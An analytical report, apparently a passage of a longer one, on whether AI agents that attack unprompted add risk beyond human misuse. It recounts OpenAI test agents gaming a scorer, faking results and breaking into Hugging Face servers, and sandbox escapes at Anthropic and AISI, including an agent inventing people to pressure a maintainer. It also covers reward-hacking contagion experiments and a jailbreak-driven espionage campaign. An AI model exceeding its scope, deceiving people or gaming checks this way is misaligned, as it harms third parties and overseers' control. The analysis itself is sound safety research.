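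One agent found that it could leave short messages on a server that supplied software to all the agents, and it asked the others for ideas. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that came up on the board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as a solvable one.

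Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw, so they spent days trying to fool that check instead of just submitting the flags. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully on the first night.

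The agents organized the attacks themselves. One agent handed out work to hundreds of others, and some agreed to ruin their own chances of passing to gather information for the rest. About 7% of the transcripts contain results that agents had faked, although Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious trials of the technique. The agents mostly tried to fool the automated scorer and rarely wrote about hiding anything from humans.

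### From the message board to Hugging Face

The agents tried to find clues in Hugging Face's private files about how the scorer worked. The message board and the attempts to reach the internet had started two months earlier, during training.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note on the software server, asking others for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server |
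| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of the server |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; OpenAI staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue |
| 4–7 July | The agents' traffic crashes the server; OpenAI rebuilds it and restarts the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 sets of Hugging Face login details exposed online and shares them |
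| 11 July | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 July | Agents gain administrator-level access to some of Hugging Face's systems; many agents, including the main coordinators, suddenly stop |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–20 July | An alert about its own systems leads OpenAI to discover that its agents were responsible |
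| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories, and took login details for its cloud, messaging and private-network services. They got from the first server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. Nobody checked these labels carefully, so the exact numbers are unreliable.

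When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them joined in. They often noted that Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another called the attack malicious and stayed out. A third vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering (manipulating people to get access). Between three and six agents considered reporting the activity to a human, but none did.

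Hugging Face discovered the attack with software that uses a language model to separate real threats from noise. The company then asked commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of attack commands. It instead ran an open-weight model on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days.

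The lockout on 13 July ended the attack, but most of the agents had already stopped. A large share of them stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, but don't know what it was or how much further the agents would otherwise have got.

OpenAI noticed nothing until 19 July, eight days after its agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. The alert that day was about a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems. The company now says some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

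### Similar incidents elsewhere

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into real systems, in three incidents, according to Forkast. It disclosed a fourth incident in September. Anthropic says all four happened in security tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. *A New Claude‘s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* (Paganini, 2026) describes the worst case, in which Claude Mythos 5 discovered that it could reach the real internet and then spent hours trying to create accounts there.

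AISI had a similar incident between 25 and 28 July. It ran a security challenge 122 times with seven models, and AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of the runs. Most were part of one long attempt by an agent running on Mythos 5 to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour.

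In both Anthropic's and AISI's tests, the models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking, as they had at OpenAI. Besides affecting Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents used login details leaked online to get into a stranger's account at another company, where they stored files for their attacks. OpenAI found no evidence that the agents had harmed that company's data or systems beyond using the account.

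Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes a much smaller case from everyday use, in which a man asked his agent to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system let one user cancel another's place, and it removed a stranger from the class, though nobody had mentioned hacking.

These incidents can't be used to estimate how often agents attempt such attacks. In AISI's tests, agents took unsanctioned action in about 1 run in 12: 9 of 43 runs for Mythos 5, 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0 of 44 for the other five models combined. Anthropic found six runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. Much of the gap may be due to opportunity, because AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, while Anthropic's models were supposed to have access only to a simulation.

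For its September assessment, Anthropic searched a larger set of transcripts, including 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access, and found no other case as severe. This suggests that serious break-ins are rare, although Claude read the transcripts and may have missed some.

### What a person with the same agents could have done

A criminal with control of OpenAI's agents and the same computing power could have used every technique that the agents used to break into Hugging Face. Human intruders also look for login details carelessly left online, exploit unknown software flaws, and use one compromised machine to reach the next. OpenAI compares the agents' behaviour to coordinated attacks by traditional hackers, and says that groups of attacking agents do not "rewrite the rules of security intrusions".

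To Hugging Face, the attack looked like a criminal's. The company worked out that AI agents were carrying it out, but described an attacker who had either bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used an open-weight model. It reported the attack to law enforcement, closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen login details. This response would have been just as useful against a criminal's agents, so the case supports Ngo's claim that a misused agent and a misaligned one look much the same after the first step.

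The agents' agency added risk at the first step, the decision to attack. Nobody at OpenAI wanted to hack Hugging Face, so the attack wouldn't have happened if the agents hadn't chosen it. A company listing who might want to attack it would be unlikely to include software trying to pass a test.

The number of attackers also grew without anyone's orders. A criminal would have had to assign 700 agents to the job, but these agents had other tasks and joined in after reading the message board. (Experiments described in a later section found that cheating spreads among agents in a similar way.) It is better to count this as one attack with 700 participants than as 700 independent attempts. An analyst who assumed that each agent decided independently would badly underestimate the chance of hundreds attacking together.

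The agents' unusual motive may have limited the damage. A criminal with the same access could have demanded a ransom or tried to hide malicious code in the public models that other companies download. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with those models. The agent that had organized much of the cheating seemed to lose interest once the search turned up no link to ExploitGym. Another decided on ethical grounds not to restart or delete Hugging Face's servers, but kept using stolen login details. Agents with a different task might have had a reason to do more harm.

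These agents also had an honest owner. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face login details among files that its agents had stored, and it contacted Hugging Face, whereas a criminal would have kept quiet. Like the biologist whose agent orders dangerous DNA, OpenAI could stop its agents as soon as it understood what they were doing, but it didn't understand until a week after Hugging Face had ended the attack on its own.

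In the expected-harm formula, agency raised the attempt rate, made little difference to the chance of success, and probably led to less damage than a criminal would have wanted. Criminals also direct AI agents in attacks, which a later section covers.

### Did the agents go rogue?

The agents were trying to pass their makers' test, so it is misleading to call them "rogue", which suggests software that has turned against its makers. Many headlines used the word, including Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. The attack also doesn't fit METR's definition of a rogue deployment very well, because OpenAI had launched the agents itself. People regained control within days, so it wasn't a loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report*'s sense either.

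*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, from the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, nevertheless calls the incident "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of one way that people could lose control of AI. The panel gives no probability of that happening, but notes that stopping these agents doesn't show that people could stop more capable ones.

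Whether the agents chose the decisive step matters more for comparing attackers than whether they were rogue. OpenAI had told them to hack something and had switched off their safeguards, which is a reason to doubt that the choice was theirs. But the instructions named a target and a flaw, and made clear that nothing else would count. The agents discussed this limit at length and then looked for ways around it.

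Agents also did similar things on tasks unrelated to hacking. In May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using web pages it couldn't open, and it tried to break through the network restrictions to reach them. Another had to give a social media post a particular time, which the website didn't allow, so it took full control of its computer and changed the time that way. Training rewarded such successes, and OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one training run. The hacking test probably made an attack more likely, but agents already had a habit of getting around restrictions.

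The missing safeguards are a better reason to expect fewer attacks in ordinary use. In OpenAI's later experiments, the instructions and software that surround its public products could cut agents' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But a hundred times as many runs would cancel out that reduction, and it doesn't apply to agents that run without these protections inside AI companies and testing institutes, where most of the known incidents happened.

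OpenAI calls the attack an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, very long runs and messages from other agents. Each of these conditions is fairly common by itself. Missing files and broken links can make ordinary office tasks impossible, and developers are deliberately training agents to be more persistent and to work together.

The Anthropic and AISI incidents are harder to classify, because the agents may not have known that their targets were real. An agent that attacks a real company because it believes the company is part of a simulation is making a mistake in Shah and colleagues' sense, not pursuing a harmful aim. In July, Anthropic gave this kind of explanation and mostly blamed the test set-up. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* explains that Anthropic's September assessment contradicted that account. The assessment concluded that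 the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, which Anthropic judged to be misaligned behaviour.

AISI says its evidence on what the agents believed is mixed. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, points out that AISI hadn't told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. AISI replies that it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. A human security tester probably wouldn't need to be told not to invent people to deceive a stranger. The Hugging Face case is clearer, because many of those agents wrote that the attack was out of scope but carried on with it.

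Hugging Face reported a crime before it knew that OpenAI was involved. That is hard to reconcile with the suspicion of some commentators, reported by Pinsent Masons, that the incident was a publicity stunt to show off powerful models. The publicity has also brought OpenAI legal scrutiny. According to PBS, Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company, and 15 attorneys general have asked it to preserve its records.

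### What the investigators could not check

Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI. They and the company agreed on seven questions in advance, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. They didn't study how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or what the agents did to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* stresses that their work was not a full investigation of root causes, and notes that campaigners have asked the US government for one.

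The transcripts were also far too long for the three investigators to read, so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but couldn't rule that out.

The main facts are still well established, because Hugging Face and OpenAI each found the same break-in in their own records. The findings about motives and the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans are less certain, because they depend on how well an AI model read the transcripts.

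The investigators couldn't access the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it and locked it away. They therefore couldn't rerun the model with only solvable tasks, or without a message board, to find out which condition mattered most.

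## Does AI agency add attackers who would not otherwise exist?

AI agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to pass a test, with no malicious person involved. But breaking into a software company is very different from killing thousands of people. The extra risk of mass harm from AI agents would depend partly on how many people already want to cause such harm and how many of them could.

### How many people would cause mass harm?

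In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world where anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Almost everyone would choose not to, but among billions of people, some would do it out of ideological hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the people who would destroy civilization even if they would suffer greatly themselves. He finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, which would be more than 8,000 worldwide.

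The one-in-a-million figure is a guess, and Bostrom leaves open whether anyone will invent something so destructive and so easy to use. The economist Robin Hanson, in a reply also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that the world is heading toward such an invention. He has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming more destructive with guns, germs, hacking or anything similar.

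The record of real attacks is fairly reassuring. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes a University of Maryland database of 593 cases since 1990 in which non-state groups or individuals, mostly with ideological motives, pursued or used chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Only 284 cases reached an attack or attempted attack, and only 28 of those involved a biological agent or toxin. The attacks killed at least 546 people in 35 years. Cases have generally become rarer since about 2000, and at least 43% of the attacks took place during an insurgency, where the attackers were presumably trying to win a war rather than end civilization.

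These figures come from public sources, so they miss some cases. They also come from a world in which such weapons are hard to make, and more people might try if it were easy. Plotters are known to have abandoned 32 plots, and after at least 12 of these they plotted to use conventional weapons instead.

Binder finds that the attackers who wanted chemical or biological weapons generally lacked significant expertise in either field. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes the cult's biological weapons programme as the most extensive non-state one discovered so far. NTI knows of only one other non-state effort to make and spread anthrax or airborne biological weapons, the anthrax letters posted in the United States in 2001.

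Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggests in *The Adolescence of Technology* that this is because ability and motive may be "negatively correlated". Someone who could make a biological weapon probably has a doctorate, a disciplined personality and a promising career to lose. Exceptions include Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who became the Unabomber, and Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax letters.

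Amodei worries that AI will break this correlation by giving a disturbed loner the skills of a virologist. He thinks the best objection is that such people may not use those skills. Even with an AI's help, making a biological weapon could take months, and most of them may not have the patience.

### When the task supplies the motive

An AI agent could cause harm without having motives like those of the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom distinguishes destructive acts that appeal only to people with very unusual values from those that ordinary incentives encourage. If only one in a million leaders would launch a nuclear first strike, there is little danger in a handful of leaders having the weapons. The danger is much greater if striking first is the safest option, because then a normal leader might do it.

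Unprompted harm by agents is more like the second case. The analyst's agent in the earlier example broke into a company's network because the best figures were there, and any agent given the same task would have the same reason to do so. The attempt rate for agents therefore depends on how often a harmful shortcut is available and how often they take it.

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, studied this in September at a security laboratory of the Chinese company Tencent. They gave five AI models simulated office and IT tasks, such as sorting email or planning how to undo a faulty software update. Each task came with limits, for example that the agent must not delete any messages, and the agent could always finish or stop safely without breaking them. The experiment varied three factors:

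- **Pressure:** whether the task was urgent.
- **Degraded constraints:** whether the agent could still see its limits. Long tasks produce more text than a model can handle, so developers often replace the earlier text with a summary. In the degraded condition, the summary kept the goal but left out the limits.
- **Unsafe opportunity:** whether the software let the agent take a forbidden action.

The study was *factorial*, meaning it tested every combination of its factors. It ran each of the eight combinations five times with each of five models on each of six kinds of task, for a total of 1,200 runs. A run counted as a violation only if the agent took a forbidden action that had an effect.

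| Could the agent see its limits? | Was a forbidden action available? | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0% |
| No | No | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 9% |
| No | Yes | 55% |

The two zeros are uninformative because agents in those runs had no forbidden action available. When one was available, removing the visible limits raised the violation rate from 9% to 55%. Pressure had a smaller effect, raising the rate from 49% to 61% among runs with a forbidden action available and no visible limits.

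Ying and colleagues then tried ten new kinds of task with all three risk factors present. Agents broke their limits in 62% of 250 runs, with rates ranging from 30% for hy4-preview to 92% for minimax-m2.7. When the researchers repeated the runs with the limits visible throughout, they found no violations. Agents whose summaries kept the limits didn't break them either, so summarizing alone didn't cause the violations.

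In one task, the agent had to prepare a plan for restoring an earlier version of some software but wait for a manager's approval before carrying it out. Agents whose summaries omitted the instruction to wait restored the old version in all 25 runs.

Developers can therefore prevent many violations with little effort by keeping the limits in the summary. This may not be enough, because agents that could see their limits still broke them in 9% of the first study's runs when they had the chance. Even an agent with no violations in 250 runs could have a true violation rate of about 1%, which would mean about 10,000 violations in a million similar runs.

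### From office tasks to mass harm

The agents with the highest violation rates worked from an incomplete summary that gave no sign they were breaking a rule. An employee given the same summary might also have restored the software, so many of these violations are closer to mistakes than to attacks. The 9% figure is better evidence that agents will knowingly break a rule. The paper calls every violation a "loss of control", but its examples include deleting three emails, which is very different from the irreversible loss of control that the *International AI Safety Report* describes.

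The study can show which conditions make violations more likely, because the researchers changed one condition at a time. Like Huang and colleagues' simulated cases, it can't show how common violations are in real use, and Ying and colleagues say that their pooled rates "are not deployment rates".

The results are even less informative about mass harm. An agent may need a written rule to know that a manager must approve a software change, but not to know that it shouldn't start an epidemic. The forbidden actions in the study each took a single command, whereas making a biological weapon would take many steps, including some in a laboratory. Killing thousands of people would also help an agent complete very few ordinary tasks.

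Many tasks would become easier with more money, computing power or access to other people's systems, which an agent could get by hacking. Agency is therefore more likely to add attackers in cybersecurity than in biology, at least while agents have ordinary tasks. Some of those attacks could still kill people. For example, an agent that took over a hospital's computers to run its own calculations could shut down equipment that patients depend on, without aiming to kill anyone.

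*Who would destroy the world?* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2016) raises a similar concern about people. It distinguishes "agential terror" from "agential error", in which someone causes a catastrophe by accident. In its example, 500 people out of a population of 10 billion have access to a button that would destroy the world. If each had a 1% chance of pressing it by mistake in a given decade, the chance that at least one of them would do so is more than 99%, even if none of them were malicious.

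The attempt rate for agents may also rise as they become more capable. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three reasons to expect more danger from more capable AIs. They are more likely to become so misaligned that they deliberately deceive their developers, because more of their reasoning may be hidden. People will also give them more access and less supervision, because doing so is productive. And they will be better at causing harm if they try. The first two could lead to more attempts, and the third could make an attempt more likely to succeed.

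Redwood Research guesses that, if developers take no special precautions, the total risk from AIs that make AI research three times as fast would be about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. The equivalent chance rises to about 5% for AIs that make it ten times as fast, and 25% for AIs just capable enough to automate it completely. The post says these guesses are very uncertain, but the hundredfold increase illustrates why today's low attempt rate may not last. An AI that escapes and acts on its own motives, like the one Greenblatt describes, would also have more reason to cause mass harm than an agent doing an office task.

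The effect of extra attackers depends on how many it would take to destroy civilization with an easily made weapon of mass destruction. Nobody knows whether that number is one or many thousands, so Bostrom treats each power of ten as about equally likely. He estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the group of people who would use such a weapon this way, would reduce the risk by only about 5% or 10%, because halving changes the group's size by less than a third of a power of ten.

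By the same reasoning, if 8,000 people were already able and willing to destroy a city, adding 8,000 AI attackers would increase the risk by a similarly small amount. They would add far more risk in today's world, where very few people can make a weapon that could destroy a city and perhaps none of those people wants to use one.

### Replacing accomplices

AI can also add human attackers by letting people do alone what used to require many helpers. A general can't seize a country without soldiers to take the streets and officials to run the ministries, and any of them may refuse or tell someone. *AI-enabled coups* (Tom Davidson et al., 2025) argues that AI systems could do enough of this work to let a small group seize power without widespread support. Similarly, Amodei argues that existing dictatorships are limited in how repressive they can be because they need humans to carry out their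 orders.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coup needs the cooperation of 50 people in important jobs, and each has a 90% chance of cooperating. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them cooperate is about 0.5%. If obedient AI agents replace 40 of them, the chance that all ten of the others cooperate is about 35%. Real plotters choose people they trust, and people are more willing to obey when they see others obeying, so 0.5% is probably too low. But each additional person who has to agree still makes the plot more likely to fail.

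Replacing human accomplices with AI agents raises the chance of success in the expected-harm formula. It probably also raises the attempt rate, because some leaders who would have given up for lack of support will decide that a coup is worth trying. The harm is human-directed, since a person chose the aim. It depends on the agents' autonomy but not on their agency, because the plotters want accomplices that can work without supervision and have no aims of their own.

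*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025) found that AI systems were far more likely than people to carry out fully unethical instructions. Participants could ask either a person or an AI system to cheat for them, and they didn't always ask the AI system for more cheating. Cheating in an experiment is much less serious than helping with a coup, and companies train their models harder against serious crimes. Still, the study suggests that someone who uses an AI system instead of a human accomplice can avoid the reluctance a person might have about doing something wrong.

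A coup also requires physical force, which most AI systems lack. Agents can take over the work of programmers and analysts well before they can replace soldiers. Amodei's worst case involves swarms of millions of AI-controlled armed drones, which no country has yet.

A comment on *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters who rely on AI would also make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power for itself, because they would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup and couldn't easily use other people to control it. The comment concludes that human coups would mostly happen where nobody would otherwise have seized power, rather than where an AI would have.

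### Can developers keep the attempt rate low?

Developers have more control over AI systems than governments have over people. Bostrom doubts that anything short of re-engineering human nature could greatly shrink the apocalyptic residual. A company that trains a model to refuse harmful requests, or to stay within its limits, changes every copy it runs. This could make agents much safer than an equal number of people if the training works. If the training fails in some situation, though, every copy may fail there.

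Refusal training has limits. In the cheating experiments, explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced the machines' compliance with requests to cheat but usually didn't eliminate it. Refusal training also gives little protection against people who control the model, and Davidson's plotters could easily be leaders of the company that made it.

A second advantage is that developers can test a model's propensities before they release it. A developer can put a model through the same temptation a thousand times, which an employer can't do with a job applicant, and then fix whatever makes it misbehave. The missing limits in Ying and colleagues' summaries are one fixable cause.

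Tests are less useful for ruling out very rare behaviour. To be 95% confident that a model attacks in fewer than 1 in 10 million runs, a developer would need about 30 million runs without an attack, all of them closely resembling real use.

The last objection is that the most dangerous attackers may be states, which don't need an AI to supply a motive. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* covers catastrophes that could happen even if AI systems did what people wanted. It describes war as perhaps the most concerning route to such a catastrophe, partly because new technologies have often been destructive in war and partly because AI-enabled biological and cyber weapons seem feasible soon. A government that wants such weapons can already hire scientists and order soldiers to use them.

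Even if states account for most of the expected harm, agents that attack unprompted would still add to it, and the methods used against states wouldn't necessarily stop them. Governments deter each other by threatening things the other side values, such as its cities and armies. Those threats don't work against an agent that breaks into a network to finish a task.

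## Do speed and scale come from agency or from automation?

An AI agent can work all night at several operations a second, whether it attacks unprompted or a criminal has sent it. One owner can run thousands of copies of it, and so can a criminal. Speed and scale are among the usual reasons to fear agents that attack unprompted, but to be fair, those agents should be compared with ones that criminals have sent.

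An attack that a criminal carries out with AI agents can still differ from one the agents start unprompted when the criminal has decisions to make. The agents may have to wait for those decisions, which slows the attack, and the criminal might call it off. An unprompted attack has no criminal to wait for or to call it off.

### An espionage campaign with a few human decisions

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into organizations in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

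Claude's training should have made it refuse, but the hackers said they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences, and their software split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate by themselves. Anthropic noticed the campaign because of its sustained activity, and spent the next ten days banning accounts and notifying victims.

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It mapped the targets' networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps: the move from scouting a network to breaking in, the use of stolen login details to go deeper, and the choice of which data to take.

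| Part of the attack | AI's time | People's time | What people decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | Whether to break in |
| Extracting data | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | What to take |

These decisions didn't slow the hackers much. Even if the AI needed only an hour for the first part and the person took the full ten minutes, the person accounted for a seventh of the total time. Agents that consulted nobody would have been only slightly faster, unless a request had to wait while the operator slept.

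Human approval puts a tighter limit on scale. A hacker who spends ten minutes on each decision can make 48 in an eight-hour day, however many agents are running. But the hacker can remove this limit by telling the agents to act without approval. The agents would then have more autonomy, but a human would still be directing the harm.

The attackers kept checking Claude's work partly because it made things up. It often overstated its findings, and it sometimes reported login details that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Criminals will have less reason to check as models become more reliable, so checking is likely to become less of a bottleneck for misuse as well.

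Human restraint is harder to replace. A spy who learns that the next target is a hospital may stop, out of conscience or because the outcry would embarrass the government paying for the operation. When an agent attacks unprompted, nobody consults its user, who might have objected just as strongly. The only restraint left is whatever reluctance the developer trained into the model. A few of the agents in the Hugging Face attack showed some reluctance, but most joined in. Anthropic doesn't report how often the hackers in its own case refused a step, so that campaign doesn't show how strong human restraint was.

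Anthropic estimated the 80 to 90% figure from the pace and pattern of the hackers' requests, and could see only what they did with Claude. The company also argues in the same report that defenders need Claude, which gives it some interest in presenting the attack as a turning point. Still, the division of labour the report describes is plausible, and later tests have shown that AI systems can do even more of the work.

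### What has come out since

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen a "marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). Many of the attackers had combined agent software written for security testers with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The NCSC said that AI was giving them more speed, scale and persistence at lower cost, but that the weaknesses they exploited weren't new and the agents' tools did nothing a typical attacker couldn't already do.

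NCSC takes the same view of the longer term in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026). It predicts that AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient and let them operate on a larger scale. We would expect this if speed and scale come from automation. But the forecast is about people and governments, so it doesn't address AI agents that nobody has told to attack.

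Automation may help unskilled attackers the most. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also describes one model building on progress another model had made against the same target, which saved time and money. A victim that only partly repairs the damage from one attack may therefore be cheaper to attack again, even for a different attacker.

### The cost of an attack without human help

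AISI's Zero Energy test, described earlier and reported by Constantin, gives the best public figures on what an attack costs when people provide only the goal. The simulated company does commercially sensitive research. AISI built its network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
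| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage contrasted this with the five months AISI spent on the network, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it. A fairer comparison is with April, when Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish "The Last Ones", an easier AISI test with 32 steps. AISI reported that Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The NCSC called the December results "a major step change" in the title of its response.

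At the median cost, a hundred runs would cost $16,800, and someone with enough computing power could start them all at once. Some of those runs might fail against real companies. Even on this one network, 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%. Besides the missing safeguards and the set-up error that let the models start inside, Zero Energy had no cloud systems or real users and was smaller than most corporate networks. That gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do.

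No security team was watching during the test, and this condition matters most for judging the attack's speed. Fifteen hours is fast enough against a victim that takes a week to react, but not against one that reacts within an hour. The test therefore shows that the models can finish such an attack cheaply, but not that they can finish it before a defender responds.

People can get all of this speed and scale without any agency on the AI's part. The price is likely to fall even for people the leading companies would refuse to serve. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, AISI found that a long attempt at one of its network tests cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. These prices are per attempt, and an attempt with a cheap model may fail. On The Last Ones, open models were about seven months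 behind the best closed ones.

Cost limits criminals, who usually won't pay more for an attack than they expect to gain from it. An agent that attacks without being told to is spending its owner's money, and it may continue until the budget runs out, even if the attack costs far more than the task is worth to the owner.

### When many agents go wrong together

Agency may also affect scale by leading many agents to misbehave at the same time. Given the same impossible task, a thousand copies of one AI model are more likely to react alike than a thousand employees, because the copies share the same training. Among the employees, some will complain, some will give up, and a few may cheat. Agents can also learn bad behaviour from each other, as when about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

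In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how cheating spreads among agents. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on six commercial models, and registered each experiment's design and predictions beforehand. About 80% of the agents were copies of a single model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade tailoring the program to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that input. In many experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' programs, with each one labelled as accepted or rejected.

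| What the Luna agents could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |
| Neighbours' work in a large network, with no cheating | 2% |
| Neighbours' work in a large network, with some cheating | 44% |

The reviewer in the fourth row rejected 171 of the 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them also cheated, so catching a cheat didn't always stop it from spreading. The label still affected copying, which fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

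In the last two rows, Vaid arranged agents in 12 networks of 256, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 others were always honest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When they posted warnings about the faulty test, it ended at 12%. Warnings worked much less well once the record labelled a cheat as successful. Despite a warning, 82% of agents then cheated, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

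The comparison between neighbours is weaker evidence than the rest because all the agents in a network worked on the same problem, which may lead neighbours to cheat independently. The experiments with planted records avoid this difficulty because Vaid decided what each agent would see, and they leave little doubt that agents copy each other.

The cheating didn't always continue. When agents moved to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

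Results also differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it encountered an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the set-up. But a large difference between models is a reason to expect correlated failures, because a company that runs only one model may have almost no cheating or a great deal of it, depending on which model it picked.

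Cheating on a programming test is very different from attacking a stranger's network. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are better evidence of how misbehaviour spreads than of how often it starts.

Human misuse can be correlated too. A criminal's agents have the same faults as one another, and human attackers copy each other. If someone publishes a way around a popular model's safeguards, thousands of people may misuse the model in the same week. But people differ in their motives and fears, and most who learn of the workaround won't use it. Copies of one model differ much less, and when they attack unprompted, no one has decided how many should take part.

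### The same average, but a worse bad year

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose unprompted agents make an average of 0.1 attempts a year, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success. That gives an average of 0.001 successes a year. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a given year is about 0.1%.

Now suppose the agents all run on one model that behaves well except in one situation, which comes up on average once in 1,000 years and sets off 100 attempts at the same time. The average is still 100/1,000 = 0.1 attempts a year, so the average number of successes is still 0.001 a year.

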